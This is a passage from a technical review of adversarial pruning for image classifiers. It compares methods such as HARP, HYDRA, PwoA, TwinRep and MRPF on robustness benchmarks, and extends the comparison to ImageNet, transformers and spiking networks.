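$$L_H=\lambda_x\sum_l\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z_l)-\lambda_y\sum_l\mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Z_l)$$

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other. Here, it measures how strongly $Z_l$, the output of layer $l$, depends on the images $X$ and on their correct classes $Y$. To estimate the dependence on $X$ for a batch, the program scores the similarity of every pair of images, does the same for the layer's outputs, and checks whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together. Lowering the dependence on $X$ should make the layer react less to an attacker's change, and raising the dependence on $Y$ preserves the information needed for classification.

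The procedure takes 150 epochs:

1. Keep an unchanged copy of the robust network as the teacher.
2. Prune the student with ADMM for 50 epochs, using the two terms above in place of the robust loss. Every layer has the same pruning ratio.
3. Fine-tune the surviving weights for 100 epochs, again without adversarial examples.

Jian and colleagues tested PwoA on a Wide ResNet, a ResNet with many more channels per layer. The dense network had 88.2% clean accuracy and 52.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The table gives clean and robust accuracy after pruning with three different objectives:

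| Sparsity | Cross-entropy only | Distillation only | Distillation and HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 93.6% / 0.0% | 88.7% / 48.3% | 88.5% / 49.0% |
| 87.5% | 93.3% / 0.0% | 88.4% / 44.9% | 88.7% / 46.1% |
| 93.75% | 92.9% / 0.0% | 88.3% / 42.0% | 88.5% / 43.3% |

Distillation accounts for nearly all of the gain, and HSIC adds about one point. The first column shows that training with the wrong loss can destroy a network's robustness. Cross-entropy rewards confident answers on clean images but does nothing to keep the weights near a robust solution. Jian and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-100 by adding a cross-entropy term to PwoA's objective at 75% sparsity. As they raised the term's coefficient from 0 to 1, clean accuracy rose from 60.9% to 78.7% and robust accuracy fell from 26.4% to 0.1%.

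PwoA also saves training time. At 75% sparsity, HYDRA and the ADMM method of Ye and colleagues needed four to seven times as much training to match its robust accuracy, except on CIFAR-100, where they never matched it. HYDRA may have been at a disadvantage because it used TRADES to fine-tune a network that other researchers had trained with a different robust loss.

Adversarial examples become more useful as the network gets sparser. When Jian and colleagues replaced 20% of the clean images with adversarial ones, PwoA's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 2.0 points at 75% sparsity and by 5.1 at 93.75%. With the same share of adversarial examples, HYDRA reached 47.7% at the higher sparsity, compared with 43.3% for PwoA without any. A very sparse network probably can't reproduce the teacher closely enough on clean images to behave like it under attack.

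These results also cast doubt on MRPF's absolute scores. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the Wide ResNet trained with cross-entropy had no robust accuracy, yet Bai and colleagues report 11% to 19% for their dense networks on CIFAR-10. They also report 55.4% for a pruned VGG-16, more than the 52.3% that Jian and colleagues measured for a much larger dense Wide ResNet trained with TRADES. Bai and colleagues may have used a weaker version of AutoAttack than the standard one. The ablations are still informative as comparisons, as long as any such weakness affected all the networks about equally.

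### TwinRep: preparing the weights for pruning

TwinRep changes how the network trains before pruning, so that magnitude pruning does less damage. Li, Qiu and colleagues, in *Learning Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Weight Reparameterization*, replace every weight with a product of two trainable factors:

$$\theta=W_1\odot W_2$$

The network trains adversarially for 100 epochs. At epoch 30, the program removes the weights whose factors have the smallest products in absolute value, then continues training the rest. At the end, it multiplies each remaining weight's factors together, so the finished network has ordinary weights and needs no extra computation to run.

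Writing each weight as the product of two factors drives many weights towards zero. By the chain rule, the gradient for one factor is the gradient for the whole weight times the other factor, so small weights change slowly. Suppose the gradient for a weight is −0.1 and the learning rate is 0.1. An ordinary weight of 0.01 would double to 0.02 in one step. If the weight is instead the product of 0.1 and 0.1, each factor rises only to 0.101 and the product to 0.0102, a change about 50 times smaller. For a weight of 0.25, made of two factors of 0.5, the change is about half the ordinary one. Weight decay, which shrinks all the factors slightly at every step, can therefore overcome the gradient much more easily for a small weight than for a large one.

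Weight decay on the factors amounts to a sparsity penalty, although Li and colleagues present the factorisation as a way to obtain sparsity without one. Weight decay penalises $W_1^2+W_2^2$, which is at least $2|W_1W_2|$, with equality when the factors have the same size. The smallest possible penalty for a weight $\theta=W_1W_2$ is therefore $2|\theta|$, which is the L1 penalty that Barsbey and colleagues found could offset the loss of robustness from dominant filters.

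As a control, Li and colleagues multiplied the factors together before training. The network began with many tiny weights but ended up much like an ordinary one, so the factors matter during training and not just at the start.

For structured pruning they propose a variant called Channel-Rep, which multiplies each layer's filters by a trainable square matrix. Each final filter is then a weighted mixture of all the original ones, so the filters that survive can carry information from those that don't. The table compares clean and robust accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using magnitude pruning throughout:

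| Removed | Ordinary weights | TwinRep | Channel-Rep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.5% / 51.1% | 81.2% / 50.0% | 81.6% / 50.1% |
| 90% of weights | 78.0% / 48.2% | 78.8% / 49.3% | 79.8% / 48.2% |
| 99% of weights | 71.2% / 40.5% | 76.2% / 47.1% | 73.3% / 44.0% |
| 50% of channels | 78.0% / 47.4% | 77.8% / 48.1% | 79.1% / 48.6% |
| 70% of channels | 69.7% / 37.1% | 74.5% / 45.9% | 77.4% / 47.7% |

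All three columns use the same criterion and, apart from the factors, the same adversarial training after pruning. Yet TwinRep gained 6.6 points of robust accuracy at 99% sparsity, and Channel-Rep gained 10.6 with 70% of the channels removed. Before any pruning, both lowered robust accuracy by about one point. This resembles the tradeoff Barsbey and colleagues found, in which a compressible network starts out less robust but loses less robustness when pruned.

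Li and colleagues also pruned fully trained VGG-16 networks without any fine-tuning. TwinRep's network kept most of its robust accuracy with 99% of its weights removed, while the ordinary network's dropped sharply, so fine-tuning can't explain the difference. The benefit depends on the architecture, though. At 99% sparsity, TwinRep beat HYDRA by 4.9 points under AutoAttack on VGG-16, but by only 0.1 on a Wide ResNet.

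### When the criterion still matters

In other experiments, the choice of pruning criterion still mattered after adversarial fine-tuning. HYDRA kept its large lead over magnitude pruning at 99% sparsity, and the gap between removing the weights that MAD scores lowest and removing those it scores highest also remained.

Li and colleagues compared HYDRA with ADMM, which chooses weights largely by magnitude, on five architectures at 99% sparsity. HYDRA was more robust on all five, by 2.9 to 6.5 points. The methods differ in more than how they choose weights, so this is weaker evidence about the effect of that choice. Their results also suggest that a 21-point gap in robust accuracy between training losses is unusual. TwinRep's VGG-16 reached 46.3% robust accuracy with ordinary adversarial training and 46.8% under PGD with TRADES, even though the TRADES version also had extra training images.

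The starting network probably explains much of the disagreement, because a criterion can preserve robustness only if the dense network has some. HYDRA and MAD start with adversarially trained networks, where removing the wrong weights destroys robustness that fine-tuning then has to rebuild. MRPF starts with a network that has little robustness to lose, so almost any reasonable selection of channels gives TRADES a similar starting point. Bai and colleagues also tested the criteria under AutoAttack only at FLOPs reductions of 52% to 58%, where plenty of channels remain. In HYDRA's experiments too, the criterion mattered less under lighter pruning.

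Repeating the MRPF ablation on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 would test this explanation. The experiment would need to include random selection and much heavier pruning, and measure robust accuracy at several points during fine-tuning. If the criteria gave different robust accuracy at first but similar accuracy by the end, an engineer who has time for 90 epochs of TRADES could safely prune by magnitude, but one who has time for only a few would still need a better criterion.

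## How much accuracy and robustness compression costs

Papers on adversarial pruning differ in their starting dense networks, sparsities and attacks, so a robust accuracy of 49% in one paper and 46% in another doesn't show which method is better. In September 2024, Piras and colleagues published a common test. They pruned new networks with the methods' own code and attacked all of them in the same way.

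### One test for ten methods

The survey behind the test sorts 26 methods by when they prune, what they remove, how they distribute removals across layers, and how they choose what to remove. Twenty-one can remove single weights and 13 can remove whole filters, including eight that can do both. Eleven methods use an importance score. Most of the others remove the smallest weights, some after training the network to depend less on those weights. Piras and colleagues found that papers with an elaborate criterion rarely compare it with plain magnitude pruning.

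Piras and colleagues benchmarked ten methods that remove single weights, and also used four of them to remove filters, on ResNet-18 and VGG-16 with CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They removed 90%, 95% and 99% of single weights, but only 50%, 75% and 90% in filter pruning, because networks tolerate filter pruning less well. They ran AutoAttack at 8/255 on every test image.

The original code did not always reproduce the original results. MAD and RST fell short of their original results on CIFAR-10, and several methods needed new code for SVHN. Of the 168 planned networks, 14 have no result, all on SVHN. HYDRA's developers had used extra training images, which Piras and colleagues left out to keep the comparison fair.

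Each combination has only one network, so the results don't show how much a second training run would differ. The choice of test images also adds uncertainty. With 10,000 images and a robust accuracy near 45%, the standard error is about half a percentage point. A one-point lead is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

### The cost on CIFAR-10

The table gives clean and robust accuracy, in percent, for ResNet-18 after individual weights are removed. The dense column is blank for FlyingBird and TwinRep because they don't start from a finished dense network.

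| Method | Dense | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 81.30 / 49.48 | 83.38 / 45.40 | 83.38 / 45.69 | 83.11 / 45.50 |
| FlyingBird | | 80.69 / 46.49 | 77.42 / 46.10 | 75.40 / 42.02 |
| HYDRA | 79.28 / 46.92 | 76.74 / 43.34 | 76.16 / 42.45 | 72.21 / 38.80 |
| ADMM | 79.06 / 44.42 | 80.54 / 43.68 | 79.33 / 42.56 | 71.17 / 37.21 |
| TwinRep | | 76.37 / 42.93 | 73.19 / 41.47 | 64.97 / 36.10 |
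| MAD | 80.27 / 43.50 | 73.67 / 41.10 | 70.70 / 38.96 | 58.90 / 29.26 |
| PwoA | 81.30 / 49.48 | 83.29 / 45.35 | 82.58 / 41.25 | 76.33 / 28.95 |

At 90% sparsity, the five methods whose starting accuracy is known lost between 0.7 and 4.1 points of robust accuracy. At 99%, they lost between 4.0 and 20.5 points. Clean accuracy is a poor guide to these losses. At 95% sparsity, PwoA's network classified clean images slightly better than the dense network but lost 8.2 points of robust accuracy.

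The method that loses the least robustness doesn't always produce the most robust network. At 90% sparsity, ADMM lost only 0.7 points, but HARP's network was 1.7 points more robust because its dense network had started five points higher. HARP led HYDRA by 2.1 points at 90%, slightly less than the 2.6-point gap between their dense networks. HARP kept more of its initial robustness than HYDRA only at higher sparsity. At 99%, it led by 6.7 points, more than the gap between their dense networks can account for.

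HARP and PwoA offer a cleaner comparison, because Piras and colleagues used both to prune the same dense network. The two methods were equally robust at 90% sparsity but 16.6 points apart at 99%. HARP uses adversarial examples and sets a different pruning ratio for each layer, whereas PwoA does neither, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters more.

HARP's drop in robust accuracy may come from its 100 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning rather than from the missing weights. Robust accuracy fell by about four points between the dense network and 90% sparsity, then stayed level as pruning removed nine tenths of the remaining weights. If the missing weights had caused the first drop, removing more of them should have caused another. Chen and colleagues' dense ResNet-18 lost 7.5 points late in training without any pruning, and HARP's two-point rise in clean accuracy also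 suggests that fine-tuning changed the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Training the dense network for another 100 epochs would show how much of the loss comes from compression.

The cost also depends on the architecture. These are the points of robust accuracy each method lost relative to its own dense network, with a minus sign for a gain:

| Method | ResNet-18 at 90%, 95%, 99% | VGG-16 at 90%, 95%, 99% |
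|---|---|---|
| ADMM | 0.7, 1.9, 7.2 | 1.7, 3.2, 10.3 |
| HYDRA | 3.6, 4.5, 8.1 | −1.0, 0.2, 7.2 |
| HARP | 4.1, 3.8, 4.0 | 2.3, 3.9, 3.1 |
| MAD | 2.4, 4.5, 14.2 | 0.5, 2.2, 14.4 |
| PwoA | 4.1, 8.2, 20.5 | 14.6, 18.7, 29.7 |

On VGG-16, HYDRA's network at 90% sparsity was a little more robust than the dense one and one percentage point more robust than HARP's. PwoA did much worse than on ResNet-18. At 90% sparsity, it lost nearly a third of its robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy fell from 80.18% to 67.50%.

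Removing 90% of the weights lowered robust accuracy by at most about four points, except with PwoA on VGG-16. With 99% removed, HARP still lost at most about four points on either network, while the other methods lost at least seven.

The SVHN results are too erratic to show reliably how much accuracy and robustness pruning loses. FlyingBird's ResNet-18 had 39.81% robust accuracy at 90% sparsity, 47.43% at 95% and 41.80% at 99%. When TwinRep removed filters from the same architecture, robust accuracy rose from 37.33% at 50% sparsity to 45.28% at 75%. Bad training runs are a more likely explanation for this eight-point rise than heavier pruning. This is one reason Piras and colleagues draw their conclusions mainly from CIFAR-10.

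### Single weights against whole filters

Filter pruning generally costs more robustness at the same stated sparsity. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, with 90% of single weights removed in the last column for comparison:

| Method and network | Filters, 50% | Filters, 75% | Filters, 90% | Single weights, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM, ResNet-18 | 42.68 | 40.79 | 37.30 | 43.68 |
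| HARP, ResNet-18 | 42.73 | 42.09 | 41.59 | 45.40 |
| PwoA, ResNet-18 | 44.79 | 37.85 | 28.56 | 45.35 |
| TwinRep, ResNet-18 | 45.58 | 45.21 | 44.30 | 42.93 |
| ADMM, VGG-16 | 39.67 | 37.74 | 31.79 | 39.92 |
| HARP, VGG-16 | 40.01 | 39.14 | 35.62 | 42.83 |
| PwoA, VGG-16 | 30.15 | 24.91 | 18.39 | 30.49 |
| TwinRep, VGG-16 | 43.13 | 42.77 | 42.14 | 41.84 |

At 90% compression, ADMM, HARP and PwoA scored 3.8 to 16.8 points lower when pruning filters than when pruning single weights. TwinRep scored slightly higher with filters. Its Channel-Rep variant mixes filters, which may protect the network when whole filters are removed. But TwinRep's results for single weights were also well below the published ones, so part of this advantage may come from a poor reproduction.

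The 90% figure may not mean the same amount in both columns. Ye and colleagues, who developed the ADMM method, count filters, and removing 90% of the filters in every layer removes about 99% of the weights. If the ADMM code kept this convention in the benchmark, the filter-pruned network was far smaller than the other network, and part of the gap is due to size. HARP's developers use a third measure when they prune filters, setting a target for FLOPs.

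The choice between the two kinds of pruning depends on whether the engineer needs to save storage or time. HARP's ResNet-18 with 99% of its single weights removed had 45.50% robust accuracy, compared with 42.73% for its filter-pruned version at 50%. The weight-pruned network also takes much less storage. ResNet-18 has 11.17 million weights, so 1% of them take less than 1 MB, even with four bytes for each value and four more for its position, while half of them take 22 MB without positions. For speed on an ordinary processor, the filter columns are the relevant ones, and TwinRep's networks were the most robust in all six cases there.

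### Scores from weaker attacks

Many of the original papers report higher robust accuracy than the benchmark does. Piras and colleagues mark ten of the 26 methods as tested with AutoAttack, although their text gives nine, possibly because two of the ten come from the same paper. The other 16 relied mainly on PGD, which ran for fewer than ten steps in three cases. Several papers that used AutoAttack ran it only on selected networks.

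A single PGD attack can miss errors if its steps are too small or too large, or if the gradient of its loss nearly vanishes because the network is very confident. Combining attacks with different weaknesses, as AutoAttack does, catches more. Suppose one attack fools a network on 50 of 100 images and another fools it on 48, including four that the first missed. Separately, the attacks give robust accuracies of 50% and 52%, but together they give 46%.

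Cases where a paper gave only a PGD result for a similar sparsity allow a comparison with the benchmark:

| Method and network | Sparsity | Published, under PGD | Benchmark, under AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinRep, ResNet-18 | 90% | 49.30% | 42.93% | 6.37 |
| RobustBird, ResNet-18 | 90% | 49.09% | 43.35% | 5.74 |
| RobustBird, VGG-16 | 90% | 47.09% | 41.62% | 5.47 |
| ADMM, VGG-16 | 93.75%, against 90% | 45.00% | 39.92% | 5.08 |
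| FlyingBird, ResNet-18 | 90% | 50.97% | 46.49% | 4.48 |
| FlyingBird, ResNet-18 | 95% | 49.62% | 46.10% | 3.52 |
| ADMM, ResNet-18 | 93.75%, against 90% | 47.00% | 43.68% | 3.32 |

RobustBird, from the same paper as FlyingBird, looks for a sparse network early in training. In all the comparisons, including filter pruning, the published figures were 1.7 to 6.4 points higher than the benchmark's. In the two ADMM rows, the published network had more weights removed than the benchmark's, so it should have been less robust.

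Part of the difference comes from the networks themselves, because Piras and colleagues pruned and trained them again. Clean accuracy is measured without an attack, so any change in it must come from the network. TwinRep's ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity had 78.8% clean accuracy in the original paper and 76.37% in the benchmark. At 99% sparsity the figures were 76.2% and 64.97%, so the benchmark evidently tested a much worse network. HARP's network at 99% sparsity had higher clean accuracy in the benchmark than in its original paper (83.11% versus 80.3%), but lower robust accuracy (45.50% under AutoAttack versus 50.4% under PGD). Running the papers' own PGD attacks on the benchmark's networks would separate the effect of the attack from that of the new training.

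The differences between published and benchmark figures vary by almost five points, which is more than most methods' lead over their nearest rival, so the ranking of methods can change in the benchmark. At 90% sparsity on ResNet-18, for example, TwinRep appeared slightly more robust than RobustBird in their original papers but slightly less robust in the benchmark.

AutoAttack isn't guaranteed to find every error either. *AttackBench* (Cinà, 2025) compares gradient-based attacks and recommends testing new defences against attacks other than the usual ones, to avoid overestimating their robustness.

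### Why the ranking changes with the budget

Nearly all of these results use a budget of 8/255, but a robustness curve shows robust accuracy over a range of budgets. Running PGD or AutoAttack separately for every budget would be slow, so Piras and colleagues used a minimum-norm attack, which searches for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify an image. The robust accuracy at any budget is the share of images for which that change exceeds the budget. They tuned the attack's settings for each network on 2,048 images and ran it on the rest.

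Two networks' curves of accuracy against perturbation size can cross more than once. Suppose network A misclassifies five images after changes of 5, 6, 7, 9 and 20 steps of 1/255. Network B misclassifies two of them without any change, and the others after 9, 10 and 11 steps. A is more accurate for changes of up to 5 steps, B is more accurate from 7 to 9, and A is more accurate again from 11 to 19.

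| Budget | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 60% |
| 8/255 | 40% | 60% |
| 12/255 | 20% | 0% |

Network B looks more robust at the standard budget, but A is better at both smaller and larger ones.

Piras and colleagues plotted similar curves for the three methods. HARP's networks were the most robust under small changes and HYDRA's under large ones. FlyingBird was typically ahead only in a narrow range around 8/255, the budget that most papers report.

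Part of the explanation is that every curve starts at clean accuracy, since a budget of zero leaves the image unaltered. For ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, HARP starts at 83.38%, FlyingBird at 80.69% and HYDRA at 76.74%. At a budget of 8/255, they have lost 38.0, 34.2 and 33.4 points respectively. HARP starts highest but falls fastest, so FlyingBird overtakes it, and HYDRA, which falls most slowly, eventually overtakes both.

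These differences may come more from the training loss than from pruning. For example, a larger $\beta$ in TRADES usually lowers the start of the curve and makes the curve flatter. The ranking of two methods at 8/255 could therefore change with their fine-tuning settings, even if their masks stayed the same. Comparing each pruned network's curve with that of its dense network would help show which changes come from pruning.

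An engineer should set the perturbation budget to match the expected attacker before choosing a pruning method. If changes much smaller than 8/255 are the main concern, HARP's higher clean accuracy is an advantage. The standard ranking gives little information about how the methods would perform against an attacker who can make much larger changes.

### Does MRPF lead?

Bai, Tabia and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Adaptive Pruning with Module Robustness Sensitivity*, the revised version of the paper that introduced MRPF, claim that it consistently outperforms the best structured pruning methods. They compare it with ADMM, HARP, PwoA and TwinRep. The scores they give for these rivals are the ones that Piras and colleagues published, while MRPF's own scores are averages over three runs. TwinRep is the most robust rival in every CIFAR-10 comparison:

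| Network and column | Level stated for MRPF | MRPF, clean / robust | TwinRep, clean / robust | Robust lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 50% | 52.56% | 83.58 / 48.78 | 79.90 / 45.58 | 3.20 |
| ResNet-18, 75% | 74.47% | 81.89 / 50.86 | 79.37 / 45.21 | 5.65 |
| ResNet-18, 90% | 84.42% | 81.15 / 46.44 | 78.41 / 44.30 | 2.14 |
| VGG-16, 50% | 58.30% | 84.52 / 55.39 | 77.65 / 43.13 | 12.26 |
| VGG-16, 75% | 79.83% | 84.46 / 51.18 | 77.58 / 42.77 | 8.41 |
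| VGG-16, 90% | 88.71% | 83.42 / 48.32 | 76.26 / 42.14 | 6.18 |

Bai and colleagues make several errors in describing these results. They give MRPF's lead in robustness on the most heavily pruned VGG-16 as 7.16 points in one place and 5.55 in another, but the correct lead is 6.18 points. The 7.16 figure is the gap in clean accuracy, and 5.55 matches neither gap. On SVHN, they claim a lead of 2.19 points for the corresponding VGG-16, but their table shows 1.61.

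MRPF's advantage on SVHN is also smaller. It beats the best competing method by 1.1 to 4.1 points in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, ResNet-18 at the middle level, HARP is 0.6 points more robust and more accurate on clean images.

The stated compression levels may not measure the same thing for MRPF as for the other methods. Bai and colleagues call them sparsity in this comparison, but elsewhere they list the first two levels for each network as FLOPs reductions. The accuracies also match in three of these four cases, so the two tables apparently describe the same networks. The highest levels, 84.42% and 88.71%, appear only in this comparison.

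For a ResNet-18 pruned by MRPF, the FLOPs reduction is probably higher than the sparsity, because the method prunes the early layers most heavily. The pruned ResNet-18 in the first version of the paper keeps about 1.7 million weights, a sparsity of roughly 84%, while its FLOPs reduction is 90.7%. This estimate is close to the third level, 84.42%, which suggests that the third level might be a real sparsity even though the first two are FLOPs reductions. If so, MRPF's network in the 90% column kept more than one and a half times the 10% of weights that the column implies.

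However, the mismatch in pruning levels can't explain MRPF's lead over TwinRep on CIFAR-10, because TwinRep's robustness hardly depends on how much it prunes. TwinRep's ResNet-18 has 45.58% robust accuracy at 50% pruning and 44.30% at 90%, while MRPF's most heavily pruned ResNet-18 has 46.44%. On VGG-16, MRPF's lowest robust accuracy is 48.32% and TwinRep's highest is 43.13%.

A comparison with dense networks casts doubt on the claim that better pruning produced MRPF's lead. The four dense VGG-16 networks that Piras and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 had robust accuracies between 40.30% and 45.09%. MRPF's lightly pruned VGG-16 reached 55.39%, ten points above the best dense network, and even its most heavily pruned version was three points above that network. Pruning is mainly meant to preserve existing robustness and can't be expected to add ten points to an adversarially trained network,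 so the lead must come largely from better training or a weaker test.

Better training could account for some of it, since MRPF uses 500 epochs of initial training and fine-tunes with TRADES. Each competing method used its own training procedure, so the comparison measures training and pruning together. But better training would not obviously explain why VGG-16 is so much more robust than ResNet-18 under MRPF. In the benchmark, every method's dense ResNet-18 was 2.8 to 4.4 points more robust than its dense VGG-16, whereas MRPF's lightly pruned VGG-16 was 6.6 points more robust than the corresponding ResNet-18.

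Judging by the scores of the naturally trained dense networks, Bai and colleagues may have used a weak version of AutoAttack. A weak version could miss more errors in VGG-16 than in ResNet-18, which would distort the comparison between them.

MRPF's tables can't show how much its compression reduces robustness, because the dense networks in them had no adversarial training. Robust accuracy rises from 10.96% for the dense ResNet-18 to 48.78% for the pruned one, but the rise combines a gain from TRADES with an unknown loss from pruning. Measuring the loss requires a dense network trained with the same TRADES procedure. For example, if a dense VGG-16 trained this way reached 58% under the same attack, the lightly pruned version would have lost about three points, similar to the losses from other methods.

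The revised paper doesn't link to code or trained networks, so anyone checking the scores from the paper alone has to reimplement the method. A simpler check would be to enter MRPF on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Piras and colleagues accept new entries from a method's developers, who describe the procedure, run the benchmark's evaluation code on their trained networks and submit the results. The entry should include a dense VGG-16 trained the same way as the pruned one, and count both weights and FLOPs.

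## Larger networks and other architectures

Most of the results so far come from ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on images of 32 × 32 pixels. On ImageNet, which is much harder, the same sparsity reduces robustness far more. Fewer studies cover transformers, spiking networks and language models, and only some of those studies prune different layers by different amounts.

### ImageNet

Zhao and Wressnegger pruned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The dense network came from "free" adversarial training, a cheaper variant that uses each gradient calculation both to alter the images and to update the weights. The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent:

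| Method | Dense | 90% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 60.25 / 28.79 | 55.21 / 22.57 | 34.62 / 11.24 |
| HYDRA | 60.25 / 28.79 | 49.44 / 19.88 | 27.00 / 10.09 |
| ADMM | 60.25 / 28.79 | 35.26 / 11.01 | 11.41 / 3.69 |

Even with HARP, the best of the three methods, ResNet-50 lost 22% of its robust accuracy at 90% sparsity and 61% at 99%. On CIFAR-10, HARP removed 99% of a ResNet-18's weights without reducing robustness (45.6% under AutoAttack, against 45.3% for the dense network). ResNet-50 probably lost more because it had to tell 1,000 classes apart instead of 10, which takes more weights. Its final layer alone has about 2 million, eight times as many as the whole network keeps at 99% sparsity. The number of surviving weights can't explain the difference, because 1% of ResNet-50's 25.6 million weights is more than twice as many as 1% of ResNet-18's.

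At 99% sparsity, HARP's advantage over HYDRA is mostly in clean accuracy, where it leads by 7.6 points. Its lead in robust accuracy is 2.4 points under PGD and only 1.2 under AutoAttack. AutoAttack overturned 68% of the HARP network's correct answers and 63% of the HYDRA network's, but HARP still came out ahead because it had more correct answers before the attack. Zhao and Wressnegger acknowledge that limiting the losses on large datasets is still difficult.

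### MobileViT and vision transformers

Bai and colleagues did not test MRPF on the full ImageNet, but they applied it to MobileViT-xs, a small network that combines convolution with attention. With 73.92% fewer FLOPs and TRADES fine-tuning, the network reached 80.49% clean accuracy and 43.07% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. ResNet-18 and VGG-16 both reached more than 51% under AutoAttack at similar or larger FLOPs reductions. The training loss mattered for MobileViT-xs too, since its AutoAttack accuracy was 38.17% with MART and 26.68% with ordinary adversarial training.

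The lower score doesn't show that attention makes a network harder to prune. MobileViT-xs has only about 2 million weights before pruning, and Bai and colleagues do not report a dense version trained with TRADES. They may also have used a weak version of AutoAttack, which would make the score too high. On SVHN, the dense MobileViT has exactly the same clean and robust accuracy as the dense VGG-16, probably because of a copying error.

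Bai and colleagues also claim that MRPF helps complex architectures such as MobileViT most, citing a 62.7% relative rise in PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 16.97% to 27.61%. But the 16.97% comes from a network fine-tuned on clean images, and adversarial fine-tuning without MRS reached 22.80%. The same measure also shows larger rises on ResNet-18 (95%) and VGG-16 (120%).

Pure vision transformers cut an image into patches and process them mainly with attention. In *S2AP*, Piras and colleagues say they are the first to test adversarial pruning on a transformer-based architecture. Their method steers the search for importance scores toward those that keep the loss low even when the scores change slightly. This made the pruned transformers more robust, as it did for convolutional networks, where the gains were at most about two points.

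They used HYDRA for this test, which prunes every layer by the same ratio, because they thought HARP's layer ratios wouldn't suit transformers unless the method was rethought. The test therefore doesn't show whether some layers of a transformer need more protection than others. It seems possible to adapt HARP to prune single weights in a transformer, since the layers are also weight matrices and each could have its own ratio. Removing whole rows or attention heads is harder because the sizes of neighbouring matrices have to match.

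Existing layer scores for transformers measure redundancy on ordinary images. In *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, Viespoli and Nanni (2026) score each layer by the cosine similarity between its input and output, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. A layer with high similarity changes its input little, so they remove it entirely. After moderate pruning without retraining, two large transformers, DINOv2 and SwinV2, stayed within two percentage points of their original accuracy across 12 datasets.

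A layer with high similarity on clean images may still matter under attack, because it might strongly amplify or dampen a direction that ordinary inputs rarely use. Computing the similarity on adversarial examples as well would be a quick first check.

### Networks that communicate by pulses

A spiking neural network sends pulses instead of continuous values. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs over several time steps, sends a pulse when the total reaches a threshold, and then resets to zero. With a threshold of 1 and an input of 0.4 per step, the neuron sends pulses at steps 3 and 6. Because a pulse is either present or absent, the next layer can add weights without multiplying them, which can save energy on suitable chips.

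Adversarial training of such a network is slow, because each update has to run through all the time steps, and the threshold has no useful gradient. Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, therefore do most of the work on an ordinary network and convert it:

1. Train an ordinary dense network adversarially with TRADES.
2. Prune it with HYDRA or HARP and fine-tune it.
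3. Copy the remaining weights into a spiking network of the same shape.
4. Run training images through it and set each layer's threshold to 0.3 times a value that only 0.3% of the neurons' inputs exceed.
5. Fine-tune the weights and thresholds adversarially for 80 epochs, with the mask fixed.

For a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with 90% sparsity, this took 24.5 hours and gave 89.5% clean accuracy and 26.1% robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Training a sparse spiking network from scratch took 40.6 hours and gave 87.4% clean and 11.9% robust accuracy with a random mask, and 88.2% and 9.7% with the mask from the pruned ordinary network. The pruned network's mask didn't improve robustness over a random one when training started from new weights, so most of the robustness must have come from the copied weights.

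Measuring the robustness of a spiking network takes extra care because a small change in the input can leave the output the same. For example, an input of 0.3 per step also produces two pulses in eight steps. Gradient attacks may therefore miss errors, as with quantized networks. Schmolli and colleagues attacked their network using a set of approximations to the missing gradient and counted an image as correctly classified only if no attack succeeded. The network's measured accuracy under FGSM was 54.8% with the approximation used in training and 41.1% with the full set.

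The table shows how the converted VGG-16 coped with pruning on CIFAR-10, using the same kind of test with PGD at 8/255:

| Pruning of the ordinary network | Sparsity | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 92.0% | 27.9% |
| HYDRA | 70% | 90.9% | 28.2% |
| HYDRA | 90% | 89.5% | 26.1% |
| Magnitude, equal ratios | 99% | 44.9% | 9.2% |
| HYDRA | 99% | 69.1% | 15.3% |
| HARP | 99% | 85.2% | 22.9% |

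As in ordinary networks, both the scores and the ratios mattered at 99% sparsity. On CIFAR-100 at 90% sparsity, HARP was only 0.4 points more robust than HYDRA. Changing how the starting network was trained had a larger effect. These networks began with adversarial training at a perturbation budget of 2/255. Increasing the budget to 8/255 and giving more weight to the robust term of the loss raised robust accuracy at 90% sparsity from 26.1% to 40.0%, but clean accuracy fell to 83.2%.

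The method also worked on Tiny-ImageNet. A VGG-11 converted to a spiking network with 90% sparsity kept 23.0% robust accuracy at 2/255, compared with 25.8% for the dense spiking version. Pruning therefore reduced robust accuracy by about 11% in relative terms, close to the 10% loss in the non-spiking network.

Schmolli and colleagues estimated energy use by counting the pulses that travel over surviving connections, but did not measure it on a chip. The HARP network with 99% sparsity needed an estimated 8.6 times less energy than the dense spiking network. At 90% sparsity, the estimated energy use fell by a factor of 6.1 with equal ratios but only 2.2 with HARP's. HARP saves less energy because it keeps more connections in layers where each one carries many pulses, and its unequal ratios also save fewer FLOPs. However, the HARP network was more robust than the one with equal ratios to an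 attack that doesn't use gradients, with 42.2% accuracy after 5,000 queries compared with 36.3%.

### Faulty hardware

Chips that store weights in physical devices can develop faults. A stuck-at-zero fault permanently sets a weight to zero. Pruning also sets weights to zero, but the weights are chosen deliberately and the rest can usually adapt. Dangarikar and Merkel tested whether these faults do more harm to a pruned network, which has fewer weights to spare.

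They used the small MNIST network that had tolerated 80% pruning so well. After adversarial training, pruning and retraining, they set randomly chosen surviving weights to zero in software, in steps of 10% up to a total of 80%, without further training. The table gives the average and standard deviation over five runs, with PGD at a budget of 0.3:

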